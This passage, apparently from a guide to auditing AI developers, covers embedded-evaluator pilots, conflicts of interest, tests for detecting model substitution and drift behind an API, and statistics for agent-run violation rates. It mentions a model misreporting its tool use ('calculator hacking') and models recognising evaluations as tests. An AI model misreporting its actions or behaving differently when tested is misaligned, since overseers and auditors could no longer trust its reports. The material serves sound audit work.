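Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the pilots but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive".

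OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI's reply is a fair defence of starting with pilots, but the lack of an industry standard does not explain why the company offered less access than Altman had promised.

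The dispute has continued since the announcement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the organisation's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. By December 4, Apollo was using that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo may be unable to answer its main questions, since a model could behave well in that part of training and badly elsewhere. The article is short and includes no reply from OpenAI to this complaint, so it establishes what Apollo alleges but not whether OpenAI broke the agreement.

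Anthropic announced the first embedded partnership of this kind in mid-September, with Accenture. NPR reports that Accenture's evaluators will have employee-like access, nominally more than any of OpenAI's four assessors received. Another part of Anthropic already works with Accenture to promote its AI tools to businesses, so Accenture may have a stronger commercial reason than OpenAI's assessors to stay on good terms with the company it assesses. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned this possible conflict of interest, and Anthropic did not respond to its request for comment.

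### The October dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident, and thezvi reports that all three were closely involved with that work.

OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing the three researchers, as thezvi relays it, was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. The researchers' accounts focus on the company's attitude to outside scrutiny. Mikita Balesni recalls that in the week he left, external auditors were negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public pledge, and no one had a good answer. Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". *The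 White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a Fortune opinion piece by advocates for AI whistleblowers, presents the dismissals as evidence that self-regulation is dangerous.

Both accounts could be true, since employees can break a confidentiality rule and still be right that their employer is retreating from a promise. The researchers' criticisms of the embedded programme do not show that OpenAI dismissed them for those views. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more cautious with outside assessors, as thezvi warns. An assessor who depends on approved contacts would struggle to tell whether those contacts were being cautious or had nothing to report.

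### Who pays and who chooses

Developers fund some audits directly. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) compare the risk of a conflict of interest to that of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. They write that Arthur Andersen also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and looked away when signs of fraud appeared. They add that an assessor might own shares in the developer or hope to work there later.

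Auditors that refuse payment from AI companies can still have conflicts of interest. Transluce is taking no money for its pilot, but OpenAI is covering the cost of computing. METR does not accept payment from AI companies either, but it has disclosed that free computing and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship" with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with employees of these companies. Such ties are hard to avoid because the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, and people with the right skills have often worked with the developers.

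Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is less clear. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal may suggest independence, but thezvi thinks the resulting arrangement looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 spending levels. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors who worked with only one company would have to rotate after a set period. The fund would stop a developer from punishing a critical assessor by hiring a friendlier one, but developers as a group could still cut their contributions if they disliked the findings.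 Assessors would also still need a developer's permission to enter its offices.

### Terms to settle before testing

Once an auditor has found something embarrassing, the developer has less reason to be generous. An auditor who is able to negotiate should therefore get these points in writing before the first test:

- which claims, models and periods the audit covers, and whether the auditor may follow an unexpected lead
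- which version of the model the auditor can query, and what notice the developer will give before changing it
- which kinds of test the developer permits, with a promise not to suspend the account or sue over them
- how many working days of access the auditor will have, with an extension if access starts late
- which logs the auditor can search directly, and which employees can speak without permission or fear of dismissal
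- who pays for staff and computing, and what other business the two organisations do together
- who can end the audit, on what grounds, and which data the auditor keeps afterwards
- whether the auditor can publish the findings and list the requests that the developer refused

An auditor who fails to get one kind of access can sometimes ask for another. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit while varying access to the model's internals, the number of queries and the computing power. Data and computing power mattered more for estimating a fairness gap between two groups, whereas access to internals mattered more for detecting manipulated answers and lies. The fairness and manipulation experiments used small classifiers that the researchers trained themselves, so the results may not carry over to frontier models.

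The claim about exceeding authorised scope is also about a rate, so more runs would help. With 30,000 runs instead of 3,000, the auditor would expect about 30 violations if the true rate were the developer's limit of 1 in 1,000, and about 60 if it were twice that. Chance would rarely obscure a difference that large. The developer could provide the extra runs without revealing anything about the model's internals.

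But to get them, the auditor would have to tell the developer about the audit. The developer would then know which account to watch and could serve that account a different model from the one its customers use.

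## Checking which model answers

Each API response includes a model name, but only the developer knows what produced the text. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through APIs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine used dated or versioned names, but none published anything that would let outsiders confirm that the system behind a name is the one in the company's safety documents. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while API customers can request dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report does not specify which dated versions the results came from.

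The model may change between the first and last of an auditor's 3,000 runs, or the developer may give the auditor a different model from the one its customers use.

### How the system behind a name changes

Some model names are aliases, which point to whatever version the developer currently recommends. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. A snapshot name is supposed to refer to one fixed version, so an auditor should request a snapshot where one exists. Abraham and Bucknall found that five of the nine companies documented snapshot names.

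Even a name with a version number may later refer to a different model. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for "gemini-3.7-flash" to its successor, "gemini-3.8-flash", eight weeks after releasing the older model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) calls this kind of change product drift. Product drift also occurs if the provider redirects only some requests to another model. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it runs.

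Version drift can occur when a provider quantizes the model (stores its weights at lower numerical precision) to save money, or when it changes the default amount of reasoning, a safety filter or a system prompt that users cannot see. Abraham and Bucknall call any such change a silent update if it affects behaviour and the provider does not disclose it. The version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt three times in 2025. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a faulty update for the other.

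Facchini measured how much an audit result can change in a year. In September 2025 and September 2026, Facchini asked the same OpenAI snapshot, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, to decide whether to invest in a fictional startup and how much. Each round had 5,400 calls, in which only the founder's name and university varied. The model favoured founders from elite universities both times, but in 2026 the effect was about four fifths of its original size, and the overall pattern of bias differed significantly. The prompts were byte-identical, so a change in wording cannot explain the difference. But the 2025 software did not save the model name that the API returned, and Facchini presents version drift as an interpretation, not a proven cause.

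Two of the other three models in the 2025 audit had been retired by the following September, and the third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used.

### Practical obstacles

Brundage and colleagues list the practical problems evaluators face when testing models through an API. For each problem, the table adds its possible effects on the 3,000 agent runs and a precaution.

| Obstacle | Possible effect on the audit | Precaution |
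|---|---|---|
| New features, such as reasoning settings, that break old assumptions without warning | Later runs use more or less reasoning than earlier ones | Set every available option explicitly |
| API bugs that appear only after hours of testing | Late runs fail for reasons unrelated to the model | Do a full-length pilot |
| Bugs specific to very large, slow models, such as timeouts | Long tasks drop out of the sample more often than short ones | Report lost runs by type of task |
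| Quantized or weaker models under heavy load, without notice | Runs at busy hours test a different model | Run the tasks in random order, at varied times |
| Very low limits on the rate of calls | The audit takes weeks, giving the model more time to change | Estimate the duration before starting |
| Updates during the evaluation | Early and late runs describe different systems | Repeat a fixed set of prompts throughout |
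| Little ability to verify that a change has happened | The auditor combines results that do not belong together | Test for changes statistically |

They also mention shortage of time, a smaller problem for an uninvited auditor.

Routing is especially likely to affect agent tests, because one run can take dozens of calls. If a provider sent 5% of calls to a weaker model at random, a run of 30 calls would have about a 79% chance of including at least one of them, so most of the auditor's transcripts would record the behaviour of two models.

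### Testing whether two samples come from the same model

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two different answers to the same prompt do not prove that anything has changed. The auditor has to check whether two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a widely used test for this in *Model Equality Testing*.

Suppose the auditor has a trusted reference copy of a model and wants to know whether an API serves the same model. In the prompt, the auditor asks for three colours.

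1. **Collect the samples.** The auditor sends the prompt four times to each, with the same settings. The reference answers "red green blue" three times and "red green gold" once. The API answers "red black gold" all four times.
2. **Measure the distance between answers.** The Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two answers differ. "Red green blue" and "red black gold" differ in the second and third words, so their distance is 2.
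3. **Average the distances.** Two answers from the reference differ by 0.5 on average, and two from the API by 0. An answer from the reference and one from the API differ by 1.75 on average.
4. **Subtract the ordinary variation.** If *d*(*R*, *A*) is the average distance between the reference and the API, and *d*(*R*, *R*) and *d*(*A*, *A*) are the averages within each, the test statistic is *D* = *d*(*R*, *A*) − ½[*d*(*R*, *R*) + *d*(*A*, *A*)]. Here *D* is 1.75 − 0.25 = 1.5.
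5. **Find out what chance would produce.** The auditor mixes the eight answers together and splits them into two groups of four in every possible way, calculating *D* each time. There are 70 ways. Only two give a *D* of 1.5 or more: the real split and the same split with the groups swapped.
6. **Compare the result with the tolerance.** The p-value is 2/70, or about 2.9%. At a 5% tolerance, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the API serves the reference model with the same settings.

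With three answers from each, only 20 splits would be possible and the smallest p-value would be 10%. The auditor could then never reject the hypothesis, however different the answers looked.

Gao and colleagues make the same comparison on a different scale, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. They compare only answers to the same prompt, then average across prompts. Large samples can be split in too many ways to try them all, so a computer tries perhaps 1,000 random splits.

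### What the tests have found

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They gave each model 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles to continue and collected an average of 10 answers per fragment. The test detected quantized and watermarked versions (watermarking adds a hidden statistical signal to a model's text) with a median success rate of 77.4%. In summer 2024 the team applied it to 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models. The outputs of 11 endpoints differed from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than $1. The outputs of Perplexity's version of one model differed from the original's about as much as those of a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

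A failed test does not prove that a provider cheated, because differences in software can also alter outputs. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, simulated providers that try to avoid detection. When a quantized model produced 20% of the answers, the test of Gao and colleagues did no better than chance. Cheaper checks did badly even without random mixing:

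- Software trained to recognise a model's writing style was right only about half the time when it had to tell a quantized model from the original, which is no better than guessing.
- Models asked to identify themselves gave at most their family and developer, and a system prompt could make them claim to be something else.
- Scores on standard benchmarks barely moved. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, and its quantized version scored 77.8%.

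*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one API answer per prompt. The auditor generates several answers to the prompt with a reference copy of the model, scores all the answers with that copy, and notes where the API's answer ranks. If the API serves the same model, every rank is equally likely. With nine reference answers, the API's answer should come first about a tenth of the time. If certain ranks appear too often over many prompts, that suggests a substitution. Because the auditor never repeats a prompt, the queries look more like ordinary traffic. The paper reports that the test detects substitutions better than earlier tests, but it includes no trial against a provider that knew how the test worked.

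Token probabilities are much more informative than text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the letter "x" and requests one token, along with the probabilities of the most likely alternatives. These probabilities vary slightly from call to call, so the method averages them over repeated calls and compares one period with another using a permutation test. In laboratory trials, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly sampling for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

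The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. None affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. That result is compatible with Facchini's, since OpenAI could have changed how it served GPT-4.1 after the monitoring ended. No provider confirmed a change. Two did not reply to questions, and two declined to give details, though one said it regularly makes changes.

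Providers can easily prevent this kind of monitoring by withholding token probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many APIs, returned them. Cai and colleagues report that, as of March 2025, OpenAI offered them and Anthropic did not. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from a change in hardware or software, so an alarm is a reason to investigate further.

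### When no reference copy exists

Auditors can download Llama's weights and run a reference copy themselves. They cannot do this with a closed model such as GPT or Claude.

Researchers who study closed models have used the developer's official API as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did so to test "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. One service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave statistically different answers from the official ones. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) built reference fingerprints for 16 models, including GPT and Claude models, to check services that relay requests to a developer. These methods can expose a dishonest intermediary but not a developer that substitutes a model on its own API, because the reference would come from the same developer.

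An auditor of a closed model can still compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones, as Gao and colleagues suggest. This reveals changes after the first sample, but not whether that sample came from the right model. The auditor could also query the same model through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. Close agreement would be mildly reassuring, since the developer would have to make the same substitution in both places to avoid detection. Disagreement would be hard to interpret because the services can differ in other ways. Microsoft's Azure, for instance, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not.

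Stronger proof requires the developer's cooperation. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that can certify which software and weights it is running. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model in one, and with 64 simultaneous requests it produced about 3% less text per second than normal. The developer would also have to publish a fingerprint of the weights it evaluated, so that outsiders could compare it with the one from the running model. Replicate, a company that hosts models, already labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, but customers still rely on Replicate to run the version they request.

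### Drift or deliberate substitution

Most of the changes described so far have ordinary explanations, such as saving money or fixing a fault, and would affect customers as well as auditors. A developer that wanted to mislead an auditor could instead recognise the auditor's account, payment details or prompts, and send those requests to a more cautious model. Cai and colleagues describe a version in which the provider keeps the genuine model for likely audit queries and gives everyone else a cheaper one. They examined it as a possible attack and did not catch a real provider using it.

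| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat fixed prompts throughout the audit | A change over time | A substitution in place from the first call, or special handling of the repeated prompts |
| Send the same prompts from several accounts at the same times | Different treatment of one account | A developer that links the accounts, or recognises the prompts whichever account sends them |
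| Reword the prompts so that they resemble ordinary use | Special handling of known test questions | Special handling of the whole account |
| Ask established customers to run some of the tasks | Different treatment of the auditor | Differences that come from the customers' own settings |

Comparing accounts is the most useful of these checks, and the auditor can analyse the results with the same shuffling test. The second account should belong to someone with no visible link to the audit. The developer's terms may limit how many accounts one person can open, so a colleague at another organisation may have to run the second one.

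Even a clear difference between accounts could have an innocent explanation. Developers try out new versions on some users, and may route requests differently by region or price. The auditor could report that two accounts received different outputs under the same model name, then ask the developer why. Proving that the developer meant to mislead would require internal evidence.

A match between accounts is only weak evidence of honesty. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that passing the statistical test does not certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A developer might also switch to a different model only during long agent tasks, which short prompts would not detect. The auditor should therefore also run some complete agent tasks from the second account.

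### What to log for each call

An auditor who doesn't save the model name returned with each response may be unable to confirm later which model answered. Facchini's 2025 software had not saved these names, so the study had to rely on the original code and providers' billing records instead. OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough, so the code was the only evidence for GPT-4.1.

For every call, including failed ones, the auditor should save:

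- the date and time, with the time zone
- the account, the company hosting the model and the region, if known
- the model name requested and the model name returned
- every setting, including temperature (which controls randomness), reasoning effort and maximum length, with a note of any left at its default
- the full input: system prompt, conversation so far and tool descriptions
- the full output: text, tool requests, any visible reasoning, the reason the model stopped and the token counts
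- errors, timeouts, refusals and retries, with the original error messages
- the run and task to which the call belongs, and the version of the auditor's own software

If the API returns a different model name from the one requested, that is direct evidence of a redirect, but a matching name does not rule out an unannounced update. The auditor can store a hash of each input, a short code that changes if the text changes, to show later that two calls used identical prompts.

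Auditors should log errors because they may not be random. In Facchini's study, 251 of 248,400 responses did not follow the required format. For one model, these errors clustered by hour and by type of founder, so discarding them would have biased the result. Facchini recovered all 251 with a fixed rule. In an agent test, a timeout midway through a long task could hide a violation the model was about to commit.

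### Monitoring the 3,000 runs

Before the first run, the auditor could collect ten answers to each of 25 fixed prompts, then repeat this after every 300 runs and from a second account. These short answers would cost little compared with the agent runs. But if each check allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten checks would have up to about a 40% chance of at least one, so the auditor should set a stricter limit, such as 0.5%, and repeat any check that fails.

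Suppose the checks show a lasting change after run 1,800, and four of the six violations came before it. The auditor should report four violations in the first 1,800 runs and two in the remaining 1,200 separately, because the two groups may describe different systems. If the true rate before the change were 1 in 1,000, chance alone would produce four or more violations in 1,800 runs about 11% of the time, compared with 8% for six or more in all 3,000 runs. The change therefore weakens the case against the developer's claim, even though the total number of violations is the same.

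## Choosing the sample and calculating uncertainty

A violation rate is an average over a set of tasks, so it describes the model's behavior only on similar tasks. Even if the model stays the same across all 3,000 runs, the auditor's choice of tasks can determine whether the developer's claim appears true.

### Which tasks the rate describes

Suppose the hypothetical agent exceeds its scope in 1% of tasks that involve other people's accounts and in 0.02% of all other tasks. If account tasks make up 5% of what customers ask for, the rate in use is 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 0.02%, or about 0.07%, and the developer's claim is true. If the auditor makes half of the test tasks account tasks in order to find more failures, the rate in the test is about 0.5%, five times the developer's limit. Both rates are correct, but they apply to different populations of tasks.

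The auditor should first define the population of tasks, then list the types in it and choose tasks at random within each type. Reporting the results by type lets anyone who knows the real mix of types recalculate the overall rate.

Outsiders rarely know the real mix of user conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used OpenAI's private data to measure how much this matters. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They then compared the rate of misbehaviour in these replies with the newer model's rate after release. Where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which it selects because earlier models misbehaved on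 them, predicted the direction only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Models can also recognise many tests. A detector built from GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

An outside auditor could use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues ran 100,000 of these conversations through each of three GPT-5-series models, the predicted failure rates differed from the real ones by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions with errors of that size can help tell common failures from rare ones, but they are too imprecise to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%. The comparison covered only OpenAI's models, and Williams and colleagues say that public data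 would need separate validation for agents.

Auditing agent tasks also requires realistic tools. The paper's largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, mainly because the test environment did not match the real one. In a separate experiment with coding agents, a GPT-5.4 judge compared real transcripts with ones that used simulated tools. It mistook the simulation for the real transcript 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% once the simulator had the original code, past tool responses and other internal material. An auditor with an API account has almost none of this material, so a violation rate measured with simulated tools may not hold for real ones.

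### Confidence bounds for 3,000 runs

The calculations below assume that the auditor draws 3,000 tasks independently from the chosen population and runs each one once.

Suppose the auditor sees no violations in 3,000 runs. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^3,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^3,000 = 0.05 gives *p* = 0.0998%. For *n* runs, the bound is approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The exact bound is just low enough to support the developer's claim. If timeouts removed six of the runs, it would rise above 0.1%.

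Nine violations in 3,000 runs give an observed rate of 0.3%. The auditor can calculate an exact 95% interval from the binomial formula, which gives the chance of exactly *k* violations in *n* runs as C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*). C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* runs. The lower limit is the violation rate *p* at which nine or more violations would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the rate at which nine or fewer would have a 2.5% chance.

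| Violations in 3,000 runs | Observed rate | 95% range for the true rate | Bearing on the claim of under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Up to 0.10% (upper bound only) | Narrowly supports it |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.02% to 0.29% | Leaves it open |
| 6 | 0.2% | 0.07% to 0.43% | Leaves it open |
| 9 | 0.3% | 0.14% to 0.57% | Contradicts it |

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that an interval is often more informative than a pass or fail result. An auditor who needs a verdict could find non-compliance only if the whole interval is above the limit, as it is with nine violations.

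### The chance of detecting a false claim

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a violation rate that is too high. In the test where the auditor initially presumes compliance, the auditor rejects the claim if there are seven or more violations. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, this happens about 3% of the time.

If the true rate is 0.2%, twice the developer's limit, the auditor expects six violations and has only about a 39% chance of seeing the seven or more needed to detect the excess. The chance of detection rises to about 79% if the true rate is 0.3% and about 99% if it is 0.5%. To have an 84% chance of detecting a rate of 0.2%, the auditor would need 10,000 runs and a threshold of 16 violations.

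Confirming a true claim is just as hard. If the real rate were 0.05%, half the developer's limit, only about 22% of audits would find no violations. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in fairness tests, where a realistic number of queries often gave no clear answer when a model was close to the legal tolerance.

That paper uses sequential tests, in which the auditor checks the results as they arrive and stops once the evidence is strong enough. This can save queries, but the stopping rule must account for the extra false alarms that repeated checks produce.

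### Repeated runs on a few scenarios

Writing 3,000 different agent tasks is a lot of work. An auditor might instead write 30 tasks and run each one 100 times. But runs of the same task tend to turn out alike, so they provide less information than runs of different tasks.

The usual measure of this similarity is the within-scenario correlation, ρ. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes it as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. The rest comes from the agent behaving inconsistently on the same task. With *m* runs per scenario, clustering multiplies the variance of the estimated rate by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, a factor called the design effect.

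For *m* = 100 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. Dividing 3,000 by 5.95 gives an effective sample of about 504 independent runs. If the auditor sees no violations, the 95% upper bound is about 3/504, or 0.6%, which is six times the developer's limit.

When a behaviour is rare, even a correlation of 0.05 between runs of the same scenario can mean that all the risk is in a few scenarios. Suppose the agent exceeds its scope in 5% of runs in one scenario out of every 50, and never in the others. The overall rate is 0.1% and the correlation is about 0.05. An auditor who picks 30 scenarios at random and runs each 100 times has about a 55% chance of missing every risky scenario and reporting 3,000 clean runs. With 3,000 independent tasks and the same overall rate, the chance of a clean result is only 5%.

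Clustering also weakens findings against the developer. If the 3,000 runs were independent, nine violations would give a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 0.1 percentage points. The design effect raises it to about 0.24 points, so the observed 0.3% is less than one standard error above the developer's limit. Adjustments of this size are common. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for evaluation statistics, cites the finding in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that correct standard errors can be more than three times those researchers usually report.

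Increasing the number of runs to 1,000 per scenario, or 30,000 in total, would raise the effective sample only from 504 to about 589, so the auditor would do much better to write more scenarios. Changing the names and files in a template only partly solves the problem, because the agent may behave the same way in every variant. The auditor should therefore treat each template as one cluster. If there are no violations, the auditor cannot estimate the correlation from the data and has to take a value from earlier tests or report the bound for several plausible values.

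### Errors by automated graders

Few auditors can read 3,000 agent transcripts, so many have another language model grade them. The grader's sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless runs that it passes. Suppose these are 90% and 99.5%, and that the true violation rate is 0.1%. Of the three violations expected in 3,000 runs, the grader would flag 2.7 on average, along with about 15 of the 2,997 harmless runs. The apparent rate would be 0.59%, nearly six times the true one.

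*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two ways in which a run can receive a flag. If θ is the true rate, *q*₁ the sensitivity and *q*₀ the specificity, the apparent rate is *p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ). Solving for θ gives

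θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

In the example, this is (0.0059 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.995 + 0.9 − 1), or about 0.1%, the right answer.

The correction works only if the auditor knows the specificity very precisely. If the auditor believed it to be 99.4% instead of 99.5%, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero. An estimate of specificity from 1,000 human-labelled harmless transcripts has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, twice the rate the auditor is trying to measure. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had this problem when it used a classifier to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. The classifier's specificity was 96.8%, so the researchers had to set the corrected rate to zero whenever the apparent rate was below 3.2%.

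The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate on the audited transcripts as on the labelled ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a mismatch in these rates can produce severe bias when the grader is weak, because the formula then divides by a small number, which magnifies any error. An auditor takes this risk when applying a grader's accuracy on one model's transcripts to another's.

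When violations are rare, it is safer to have a person check every flagged run, about 18 transcripts in this example. That removes the false alarms but not the misses. With 90% sensitivity, finding no violations gives an upper bound of 0.11% on the violation rate, which no longer supports the developer's claim. Spot checks find few misses. If a person reads 300 unflagged transcripts and finds no violations, as many as 1% of the unflagged transcripts could still contain one. The auditor can measure sensitivity better by planting known violations among the transcripts. Better still, a simple rule in the software that runs the simulated tools can catch many violations with certainty, such as any attempt to open a file outside the permitted folder.

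### Multiple comparisons and pre-registration

An auditor with 3,000 transcripts can test each type of task, each kind of violation and each week of the audit separately, but the risk of a false alarm grows with each test. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the tolerance by the number of tests, so 20 tests at an overall tolerance of 5% get 0.25% each. This reduces the power of each test. At 0.25%, the auditor would need ten violations in 3,000 runs to reject the developer's claim, and the chance of detecting a true rate of 0.2% would fall from 39% to about 8%. An auditor with a small budget does better to name one main test in advance and present everything else as exploratory.

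Pre-registration means recording the plan before seeing the results. For this audit, the plan would cover the population of tasks, the number of runs, the definition of a violation, the grading method, the threshold of seven, and the treatment of failed runs. An uninvited auditor who doesn't want the developer to read the plan during the audit can publish a hash of it at the start and the plan itself at the end.

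Williams and colleagues pre-registered three hypotheses about their forecasts. One was that the forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that each type of misbehaviour stays as common as it was with the previous model. The data did not support this hypothesis, because the forecasts did better in 11 of 20 categories but not on average. Without pre-registration, the researchers could have emphasised the 11 successes. They also disclose that they updated their method after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the data used to check the forecasts.

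### Choosing more informative queries

Some methods get more information from each query than random sampling does. Bounded Active Fairness Auditing (BAFA), which Hartmann and colleagues developed, estimates how much better a model ranks examples from one social group than from another. For instance, a model that scores comments for toxicity may be less accurate on comments that mention a minority. The procedure is as follows:

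1. The auditor queries a small starting sample from both groups and records the model's scores.
2. The auditor trains two small substitute models to reproduce these scores approximately. One has the largest gap between the groups that the scores allow, and the other has the smallest. These two gaps form an interval for the real one.
3. The auditor queries the real model on the examples where the two substitutes disagree most.
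4. The auditor repeats the second and third steps until the interval is narrow enough.

BAFA needed 144 queries on average to estimate the gap to within 0.02 on a toxicity model that the researchers had deliberately biased, while random sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. When GPT-4.1-mini guessed people's occupations from their biographies, BAFA needed 340 queries and random sampling needed 1,748. BAFA's advantage on this task was much smaller when an error of 0.05 was acceptable (148 queries against 212), and it did worse than random sampling in the first 100 or so queries.

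BAFA needs a numerical score for each answer and a large pool of examples with known correct answers and group labels. It also assumes that the substitutes can imitate the real model well enough. The interval contained the true gap less often with GPT-4.1-mini than with the toxicity model, and Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating the interval as a guarantee when the substitute's design differs from the real model's. The method does not suit the 3,000 agent runs as they stand, because each run yields only a yes or no answer, and nearly all the answers are no.

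Predictable queries would also help a developer that wanted to cheat. According to *Fairness Auditing* (2026), a company can make its model less fair on inputs outside a finite audit set, and it has more scope to do this when more inputs are unaudited. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022), on which BAFA builds, proposed that audits should also limit how a company can change its model afterwards without contradicting its earlier answers.

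Importance sampling works better for rare violations. The auditor runs more of the tasks where violations are likely, then weights each violation by its task type's share of real use divided by its share of the sample. If account tasks make up 5% of real use but half of the runs, each violation in them counts as 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, and each violation in other tasks counts as 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) automates the search for failure-prone inputs. Using variations on school maths problems, it found that failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4 even among models with over 99.9% accuracy.

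This approach assumes that the auditor knows the real mix of tasks and has found most of the places where failures occur. In the example, one violation in an ordinary task counts as much as 19 in account tasks, so a single unexpected violation could dominate the estimate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports this problem in tests on computer code. When the sampled failures covered few of the real ones, estimates were usually far too low, but one rare failure in the sample could make them far too high.

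Another method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RARETRAP, which uses only a model's outputs and a score for how severe each one is. If the auditor keeps the 10% of prompts with the most severe outputs, generates similar prompts whose outputs are at least as severe, and again keeps the top 10%, the remaining prompts represent about 1% of the original population. The researchers used this method to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers, in as few as 200 queries. However, they generated their prompts by a mathematical rule, and they say that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use. An auditor of the agent would also need a score for how close it came to exceeding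 its scope.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to sample

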